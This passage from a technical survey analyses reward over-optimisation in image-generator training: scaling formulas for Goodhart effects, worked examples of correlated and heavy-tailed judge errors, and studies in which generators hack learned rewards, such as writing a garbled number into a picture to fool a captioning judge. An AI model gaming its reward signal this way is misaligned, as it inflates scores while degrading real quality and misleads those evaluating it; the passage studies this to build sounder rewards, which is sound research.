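This comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

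$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the judge. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where it gives an infinite slope.

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$, the derivative is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$, with a gain of $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a-b\log d-b$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, with a gain of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak value of $d$ for best-of-$n$ and at $e\approx2.7$ times the peak value for reinforcement learning. Measured in KL divergence, these points are 4 and about 7.4 times as far out as the peaks.

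Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

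KL divergence did not measure the amount of optimisation equally well for both methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model a much greater KL distance for the same gain, so knowing a safe distance for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher judge's score but no higher gold score. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, in which the penalty protected image quality without lowering GenEval accuracy, because Liu and colleagues compared runs with the same reward. If a penalised run reaches that reward while staying closer to the starting model, and both runs are past the peak, Gao and colleagues' curves also predict better quality for the penalised run.

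This experiment treats the gold model's scores as true quality. The gold model and the judges are all versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, so they probably share some errors, and any shared error counts as quality. The experiment also cannot detect the gold model's mistakes about what people want. The gap between score and quality could be larger if real people rated the quality.

Later work extended the formulas, but again with language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the extended formula explained 97% to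 99% of the variation in the results.

Image experiments show similar declines, but a decline alone doesn't confirm either formula. *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score, using 45 prompts that named common animals. DDPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method with no KL penalty, over-optimised the score. PRDP, the paper's own method, raised the aesthetic score without lowering HPSv2 or PickScore when its KL penalty had a large weight. The paper did not fit Gao and colleagues' curves to these results. We can reasonably expect quality to rise and then fall in image training too, but we shouldn't use the constants from text to predict when the fall will begin.

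### How much a second judge overstates the gain

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how score and quality can diverge even without a dramatic failure. Let the judge's score be $S=Q+E$, where $Q$ is real quality and $E$ is an error unrelated to it. Both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator draws 16 pictures and the judge picks the one with the highest score.

The largest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The variance of $S$ is $1+1=2$, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winning score averages $1.77\times1.41\approx2.50$. Quality and error contribute equally to that variance, so real quality rises by an average of 1.25, half as much as the score.

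A developer who suspects this may check the winners with a second judge, whose score is $Q+E_2$. If the two errors have correlation $r$, the second judge's score rises by a fraction of the first judge's gain:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Q+E_2,\;Q+E)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q+E)}=\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

| Correlation between errors | Rise in second judge's score | Rise in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
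| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

A second judge whose errors are unrelated to the first's measures the improvement correctly on average, even though it is as inaccurate as the first. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second overstates the improvement by 80%. Testing more pictures only makes the overstated figure of 2.25 more precise. A related judge can therefore be worse for evaluation than a less accurate one with independent errors. PickScore and HPSv2 carry this risk because they are both built on CLIP.

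This example contains only regressional Goodhart, so quality never falls. If the judge picks the best of 10,000 pictures instead of 16, the chosen picture is above average by about 5.45 in score and 2.72 in quality, so the quality gain is still half the score gain. Gao and colleagues note that independent bell-curve noise can't produce a downturn, so they attribute the one in their results mainly to extremal Goodhart.

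### When errors are extreme or run against quality

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. They are more common under heavy-tailed distributions, where the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show what happens when the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the score needed for selection rises, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to what it was before any selection.

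Suppose one picture in a thousand contains a pattern that adds 20 to 2,000 points to its score (1,000 on average), whatever the picture's quality. A group of 16 pictures has only a 1.6% chance of including such a picture. A group of 10,000 will include about ten, and the one with the largest bonus will nearly always win. That picture is of average quality, so the gain of 2.72 disappears.

A KL penalty gives little protection here. Raising the share of such pictures from 0.1% to 1% would add about 9 points to the average score, at a KL divergence of only 0.014. Choosing the best of 16 in the earlier example added 2.50 points at a KL divergence of 1.8. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence at the same time, though training may not find such a policy.

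*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. It finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the metric's errors follow a bell curve. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for language and found no clear sign of heavy tails. When they searched for word sequences with extreme rewards, they found only small gains at an enormous KL divergence. They didn't test image judges. A score with a fixed maximum, such as the share of GenEval checks passed, can't have a heavy tail, but many preference scores have no maximum.

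GRPO limits the damage from a single extreme score because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 24, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{23}\approx4.8$, however large the score. But if one score is that extreme, the other 23 pictures all get an advantage of about −0.21, so differences in quality among them no longer affect the update.

Errors that depend on quality can also do harm without being extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues instead observed a decline, which Kwa and colleagues think happened because errors and quality were not independent. One of their examples, adapted to pictures, is a judge that is exactly right about very good and very bad pictures but erratic about average ones. Its errors cancel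 out at every level of quality, so it looks unbiased. But the most extreme scores all go to average pictures, so selecting them brings no improvement in the limit.

The earlier calculation can also show when quality falls. Keep the variance of quality at 1, let the error have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let its correlation with quality be $\rho$. The change in quality from selecting the highest score then has the same sign as

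$$\operatorname{Cov}(Q,\;Q+E)=1+\rho\sigma .$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=-0.5$, the highest-scoring of 16 pictures has a score 1.77 above average and a quality 0.88 above average. With $\sigma=2$ and $\rho=-0.6$, its score is 2.85 above average, but its quality is 0.22 below. Choosing the highest-scoring picture lowers quality only if the judge's error is negatively correlated with quality and also varies more than quality does.

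A judge that improves pictures early in training can make them worse later. At first, the pictures differ a lot in quality because some have the wrong objects or broken anatomy, and the judge easily detects these faults. As training removes them, the pictures become more alike in quality. If the judge still prefers strong colour as much as before, that preference accounts for more of the variation in its scores. If the colours are also already stronger than people like, further training on those scores starts to make the pictures worse.

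### Why judging can be easier than making

A model may still be able to judge its own work usefully. People often recognise a good picture that they couldn't have drawn, and a model may likewise be better at judging pictures than at making them. For example, it can count the giraffes in a finished picture even if it often draws the wrong number.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage in language models. They call it the generation-verification gap. Take a generator $f$ and a judge $g$, and let $f_g$ be the generator's outputs after the judge has filtered or reweighted them. If $J$ is average true quality, then

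$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

Suppose a generator draws the right number of giraffes in 30% of its pictures, and 45% of the pictures it accepts as correct really are correct. Training on the accepted pictures can then improve the generator, because they are right more often than its pictures overall.

Song and colleagues give three conditions for a generator to improve by training on outputs filtered by its own judgements. First, the outputs must vary in quality for filtering to help. Second, the judge's preferences must carry information about quality. If the weights the judge gives to outputs correlate positively with true quality on every prompt, the filtered outputs will have higher average quality than the unfiltered ones. Third, the training step must reproduce the filtered outputs closely. If it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in quality, the generator improves by at least the gap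 between filtered and unfiltered quality minus $\varepsilon$.

The judge can therefore be inaccurate, as long as its scores are informative about the outputs it is given. In the worked example, selection improved the pictures even though half of the variation in the score was error.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from a language model and had the same model judge them. On school mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they explained their judgement before scoring. The smallest models had almost no gap, even though they got some answers right. Combining several kinds of check usually widened the gap. When one model judged another, the gap grew with the strength of the judge but shrank with the strength of the generator, presumably because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

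The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below one percentage point even for a model with 72 billion parameters, which answered 41% of them correctly. A model that lacks a fact can't recognise the right answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering, even though checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Filtering raised the share solved by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps close to zero.

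Image prompts probably include some tasks that are easier to check than to do, and some that aren't. Counting the objects in a picture is easier than drawing the right number, provided the judge can count. Checking whether a picture shows the right cathedral is more like checking a trivia answer, because the judge has to know what the cathedral looks like. SRUM, a method that uses a unified multimodal model's understanding part to score the same model's pictures, depends on the model being better at judging pictures than at making them.

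After training, a model's score can also rise by more than the gap for reasons other than better answers. Two of Song and colleagues' models improved by more than their filter could explain because they had learned to put their answers in the format the test expected. An image generator's gain on GenEval could be inflated in a similar way. Measuring the gap directly, before training, avoids this confusion. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, so repeating the loop did not keep improving the models.

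### Sharpening what the model already knows

A model can sometimes improve by using its own probabilities as the reward, without answering any questions about its outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard because there are so many possible answers. If that answer tends to be good, the model has "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Training on high-probability answers makes that knowledge easier to draw out.

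With the log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Raising probabilities to a power makes the largest ones larger and the rest smaller.

This can help or harm. Suppose a generator can draw only two versions of a hand, one with five fingers and one with six, and draws the correct one 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.25$, the power is 5, and training raises the share of correct hands to 88%. If the generator starts at 40%, the same training lowers the share to 12%. In both cases the model becomes more confident and its own score rises.

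Sharpening works only if the model's confidence agrees with quality, and Huang and colleagues found that it often does. They drew up to 50 answers from each of several language models and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This beat random sampling for every combination of model and task. Training one small model on such answers raised its accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 19% relative to always choosing the most probable next word.

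In some cases, selecting from more candidates made the results worse. One cause was that a weak model's probabilities were poor predictors of correctness. Another was that short answers have higher total probability, so selection favoured answers that left out the reasoning. An image generator could have a similar bias towards plain backgrounds, which are easy to denoise because they contain little detail.

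The theory also requires coverage, meaning that the model must produce the target answer often enough for training to find it. A model that gives that answer a probability of 1% needs about 100 samples on average to produce it once. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, reinforcement learning also needs a margin, meaning that the best answer must be clearly more probable than the runner-up. They show that deliberately exploring unusual answers can sometimes remove the need for good coverage, but only for models with a suitable mathematical structure.

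Defining success as sharpening suits questions with one right answer better than it suits pictures. A fully sharpened model gives nearly all its probability to its most probable answer, or to several if they tie. That is desirable for a mathematics problem, but a prompt for four giraffes by a lake has countless good pictures, and a fully sharpened generator would draw hardly any of them. Pursuing this objective therefore reduces diversity somewhat, even if every picture the generator produces is good.

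### What an own judge can and cannot add

Huang and colleagues point out that a model can't create information by training on itself. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let $W$ stand for some fact about the world or about people's taste, and let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. If the new weights depend only on the old ones, on random noise and on prompts that give no clue about $W$, then

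$$I(W;\theta_{\text{new}})\le I(W;\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An own judge is computed from $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so its scores can't get around this limit.

A generator trained only on its own judgements is limited to the information already in its weights, but it can learn to use that information better. For example, a unified model may have learned to recognise correct reflections in water from millions of captioned photographs and still draw them badly. Training on its own judgements can use that knowledge to improve its drawing. If the model sometimes gets the reflections right by chance, training can also make it do so more often. Both are real improvements in the pictures that need no new information.

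A separate judge can add information because it was trained on other data, such as people's choices or labelled photographs. A generator that was not trained on images of a particular bridge could learn something about the bridge's shape from a judge that was. It could not learn this by scoring its own attempts, however many it made.

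## What happens when image generators are trained on learned preference scores

Image generators trained on learned preference scores learn to exploit errors in those scores, even though such scores should be among the safest automatic judges to train on. The scores bring in information from outside the generator and are less likely than its own judgements to share its errors.

### The number written on the picture

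*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of using a separate judge that had not learned from ratings of pictures. The paper introduced the training method DDPO and tried it with several rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For one reward, LLaVA wrote a short description of each picture, and a text-comparison measure called BERTScore computed how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered.

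This training worked on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original generator never managed that picture, but training on easier prompts improved the hard ones too, and the improvement carried over to animals and activities outside the training set. But when prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One example shows eight turtles below garbled lettering that begins "sixx". Lettering easily misleads LLaVA, so the misspelt number earned the reward meant for a picture of six turtles.

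Nearly all the pictures of animals doing things also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that drawings of bears washing dishes may be more common than photographs of them, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. Only the second would be a fault in the judge, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Training on the LAION aesthetic score similarly turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings, but this change is easier to explain because the highest-rated pictures in that score's training data are mostly artworks.

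### One generator under several rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a unified multimodal model with about a billion parameters, using outside judges instead of its own understanding part. One run used HPS as the reward. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts object names as text. A third used an alignment model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector. They ran each for about 3,000 steps and measured the pictures on eight metrics throughout.

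Each reward improved its own family of metrics and worsened others. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores from the detector and the alignment model. Training on the detector or the alignment model raised both of their scores and lowered the other two. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge of overall quality, did not rise consistently under any reward. In the HPS run, the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

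Training on HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colour, even when the detector was also part of the reward. Training on the detector and the alignment model produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward also led to malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair had one clean and one visibly flawed picture for the same prompt, and the judges scored both. A tie counts as half correct in the accuracy figures.

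| Judge | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Alignment model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually score within seven points of 50%, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score did worse, so training on it could favour malformed pictures. ImageReward did fairly well, although it was close to chance on looks in WeGenBench. The two results are compatible because WeGenBench's pairs came from different generators and differed in many ways besides malformed structure.

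The detector and the alignment model failed differently, giving both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores did differ, the clean picture scored higher about three times in four. A detector can still recognise a tennis racket with a warped frame as a racket. Training on such a judge neither directly rewards nor penalises the damage, so structure can deteriorate while the generator learns something else.

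### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, to fill this gap. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and computes

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers. The researchers left the model's weights alone and tuned only the question, using about 200 labelled pictures. An automatic procedure collected the pictures that the current wording got wrong, wrote revised wordings in response, and kept those that fitted the labels best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

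The 80% accuracy may be too high, because the paper doesn't state that the 202 pairs were separate from the pictures used for tuning. Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards in training is a better test. The researchers measured the effect with WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For instance, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o marks each picture, and the overall score is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% looks. The arrows show the change when ArtifactReward was added, and the last column is for the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

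| Reward | Overall, 1B | Realism, 1B | Looks, 1B | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| Alignment model | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
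| Those three plus a question-answering model | 0.392 → 0.404 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

ArtifactReward raised the overall score and realism every time. The score for looks fell in three of the five settings with the 1B model and in four of the five with the 7B model. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o shares some of HPS's bias towards strong colour, even though it was not used in the training.

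The table also suggests that these runs involved more than reward hacking. Every reward, even without ArtifactReward, improved the 1B model's marks, including for realism. Training the 7B model on HPS alone raised its mark for looks from 0.553 to 0.653, but cut realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and slightly lowered the overall score. HPS probably corrected many gross faults in the 1B model and had fewer to correct in the 7B model, so HPS's biases mattered more there.

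EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a different vision-language model as the judge, gives GPT-4o's marks some support. None of the original rewards moved the 1B model's faithfulness score on it more than 0.02 from its starting value of 0.764, while adding ArtifactReward raised the score to between 0.876 and 0.930. But no human raters compared the trained generators in these tests, and ArtifactReward is also a vision-language model, so it could miss the same flaws as both judges.

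### How a near-tie becomes a full-sized update

Training can ruin pictures quickly, and a judge's blind spots and biases don't explain the speed. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame the way GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. Pictures in a group come from the same generator and the same prompt, so their preference scores are often almost equal, and the division magnifies the tiny differences between them.

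If four pictures score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, their mean is 0.7015 and their standard deviation is about 0.00112. The best picture is 0.0015 above the mean, so its advantage is $0.0015/0.00112\approx1.34$, and the worst picture's is −1.34. Four pictures with scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 get the same advantages, although the differences between their scores are 50 times as large.

Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage, because differences of a few thousandths may only be noise in the judge's scores. They show that, without the clipping and KL terms, the gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The same difference in score therefore produces a larger update when the group's scores are closer together.

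A consistent bias does more harm than noise. If four pictures are equally good, a slight bias towards strong colour is enough to rank them, and the division lets that bias change the weights as much as a real difference in quality would.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect in training by running FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with eight pictures per group. With HPSv2 as the judge, the score kept rising while quality began to collapse near step 160, with severe over-saturation. With UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. Both runs used the same algorithm, so the direction of the drift came from the judge, and amplification can explain at most its speed.

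### Comparing pictures instead of scoring them

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces the score with a win rate. A judge called UnifiedReward-Think looks at two pictures from the group at a time and picks the better one. The reward for picture $i$ in a group of $G$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{\text{number of pictures that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}.$$

A group of eight needs 28 comparisons. In a timing test, this raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

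UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, has 600 prompts with specific points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to check. Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of a sample of these checks. The last three columns are preference metrics that no run used as a reward.

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
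| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Held-out preference metrics can mislead. In the HPSv2 row, scores on both tests of prompt-following fell, but all three preference metrics rose. A developer who checked only those three would have concluded that the pictures had improved.

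Pref-GRPO did best on every measure and, according to the paper, avoided both the over-saturation and the darkness. The paper's explanation is less convincing. Wang and colleagues say win rates help because they spread the rewards between 0 and 1, which increases the standard deviation. But their formula then divides the win rates by that standard deviation. In the worked example, a judge that ranked the pictures in the same order would give them win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.373, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before.

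The row with win rates from UnifiedReward scores helps separate the causes because it keeps the old judge and changes only how its scores become rewards. This substantially reduced the dark style, so win rates seem to help. One likely reason is that they ignore how far one picture outscores another. In a group of eight without ties, the top win rate gives an advantage of 1.53, while a single extreme score can give as much as 2.65. A picture that exploits the judge unusually well therefore gets a smaller boost. But on UniGenBench, switching to win rates added only 0.7 points and switching to a pairwise judge added another 5.1, so most of the measured gain probably comes from the better judge.

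It is also uncertain whether amplification caused the collapse under HPSv2. *CANDOR* (2026) points out that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts, rather than of each group. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.05, the best of the four near-tied pictures gets an advantage of 0.03 instead of 1.34. Wang and colleagues trained their HPSv2 baseline with Flow-GRPO. If they kept this part of the code, near-ties mattered much less than their paper suggests.

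Other work supports the concern about implementations that divide by the group's own spread. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) derives a similar overestimate of advantages and tests a version without the division. In experiments on language-model agents, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that the division was the only difference between catastrophic training runs and benign ones. Those agents rarely succeeded at their tasks, so in many groups the only differences in reward came from a tiny auxiliary reward. This is similar to a group of images whose scores differ only because of the judge's style bias.

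Other papers explain the problem differently. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) also blames near-tied groups, but says their updates are weak and over-averaged and so lead to generic faces. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, since dividing by the group's spread gives every group's advantages the same overall size. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) blames the clipping. In flow models, the ratio between new and old probabilities tends to drift away from 1, so the clipping fails to restrain updates towards high-scoring pictures. Both amplification and faulty clipping could contribute, and either would let training exploit a biased judge faster.

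### When the prompt asks for something plain or ugly

Several judges have each produced a recognisable look in the generators trained on them. *DiT-Reward* (2026) trained generators with Flow-GRPO on two newer preference models, and both runs eventually showed reward hacking. Faces and objects became frontal and rigid, and the images accumulated invented detail and followed the prompt less closely. Chen, Hu and colleagues, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, describe generators that converged on a single style or on overexposed pictures. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimised for HPSv3 that scored highly because of appealing, people-centred additions but missed details in the prompt.

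These biases are easiest to measure when the prompt asks for something most people wouldn't choose. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper arguing against a universal standard of beauty for image generators, used a language model to add requests for things like poor lighting, clashing colours or blur to 300 ordinary captions. Generators drew one picture from the ordinary caption and one from the altered version. The judges scored both against the altered prompt, so the less attractive picture was usually the right choice. To determine which picture followed the prompt better, the study used a large vision-language model whose ratings agreed strongly with human ones.

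HPSv3 gave the right picture the higher score only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore. Plain CLIP, the starting network for PickScore and HPSv2.1, was right 91% of the time, and BLIP, the starting network for ImageReward, was right 97% of the time. The starting networks could evidently recognise the request, and training on human preferences made them worse at scoring pictures by it.

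The same thing happened with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, then had the judges choose the picture that matched a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 was right 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP was right 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. HPSv3 also gave Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23 and about 10,000 paintings an average of 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators.

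Some generators trained on these scores picked up the bias. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the altered prompt followed the request no better than its ordinary picture did. When prompts asked for an angry face, DanceFlux's pictures got a BLIP anger score of 0.27, compared with 0.51 for the original FLUX.1-dev. For happy faces, DanceFlux scored 0.61 and the original 0.50. Training on PickScore did less harm. It made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures more polished without significantly lowering its success rate on the altered prompts.

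Tests on faces show where part of this bias comes from. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 features of face photographs, including hair colour, age and attractiveness, one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and another preference score, MPS, ranging from 0.49 to 0.68. Its correlation with ImageReward was 0.30, and three other features mattered more. Plain CLIP and the LAION aesthetic score did not show this pattern.

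They then gave several generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to adjust the starting noise, without changing any weights. A separate network rated the faces from 0 to 1 for attractiveness. For PixArt-α, the average attractiveness rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps, and the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the faces were moving further from what the prompt requested. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 also made its faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

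People have the same bias. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Of the two real photographs in each set, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. They did this even when the instructions asked about image quality, though the effect was smaller than when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference.

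A preference score that favours attractive faces may therefore predict people's choices correctly. But it is a poor reward when a user wants something else, because it gives the average rater's taste too much weight relative to the user's request. Data selection can make this worse. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, which removes many of the pictures that divide opinion.

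Collecting more votes does not remove a bias that most voters share. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a preference model on about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. Its developers still combined that model's score with separate scores for missing and unwanted content, and with a penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they had already seen.

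## The generator's own confidence as the reward

A preference score reflects the tastes of the people whose ratings were used to train it. A developer can avoid this by taking the reward from the generator itself instead of from ratings. Kim and Cho do this with their denoising reward, SOLACE (self-originating latent confidence estimation).

### How SOLACE scores a picture

Stable Diffusion 3.5 produces a latent, a compressed array of numbers, and a separate decoder turns it into a picture. SOLACE scores the latent directly.

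For each prompt, the generator draws 16 latents. SOLACE then draws eight samples of random noise. Four are independent and the other four are their exact negatives, so the eight average to zero. It blends each noise sample $\epsilon$ into the finished latent $z_0$ at a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, just as in the generator's original training: $z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon$. Given the blend and the prompt $c$, the network predicts the direction from picture to noise, $v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. The true direction is $\epsilon-z_0$, so adding the known $z_0$ to the prediction gives an estimate of the noise:

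$$\hat\epsilon=v_\theta(z_t,t,c)+z_0 .$$

SOLACE averages the squared error of this estimate over the eight noise samples and turns it into a score:

$$S_t=-\log\!\Big(\tfrac18\sum_{m=1}^{8}\lVert\hat\epsilon^{(m)}-\epsilon^{(m)}\rVert^2+\delta\Big).$$

The tiny constant $\delta$ keeps the logarithm finite. A small error gives a high score, and halving the error adds about 0.69 whatever its original size. SOLACE repeats this at five noise levels, puts the scores on a common scale and averages them to get the reward for GRPO.

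The predicted direction also implies a guess at the finished latent, $\hat z_0=z_t-t\,v_\theta$. Substituting this into the error gives

$$\hat\epsilon-\epsilon=\frac{z_0-\hat z_0}{t}.$$

The error in the noise is therefore the error in the guessed picture divided by the noise level. A picture scores highly if the network can reconstruct it from a noisy copy. The network may succeed because the picture resembles the real, correctly captioned photographs it learned from, which Kim and Cho rely on, or because the picture contains very little to reconstruct.

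To support its hypothesis, the paper compared pictures that one model made with three sampler settings. Two of the settings used classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with the prompt and with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Average self-confidence was 0.31 with ten sampling steps and no guidance, 0.52 with ten steps and guidance, and 0.98 with twenty steps and guidance. The pictures visibly improved in the same order.

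This shows that confidence and quality can rise together when the sampler setting changes, but GRPO compares only pictures made for the same prompt with the same setting.

### The reported gains

Kim and Cho trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 iterations, which took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. The training prompts asked for scenes containing specific lettering. To score lettering, a text-recognition program reads the picture, and each wrong, missing or extra character lowers the score. For example, getting two of the nine letters in "Steep Drop" wrong would give a score of 0.78.

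| Measure | Before | After SOLACE |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Text rendering | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.288 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 5.39 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.41 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.87 |
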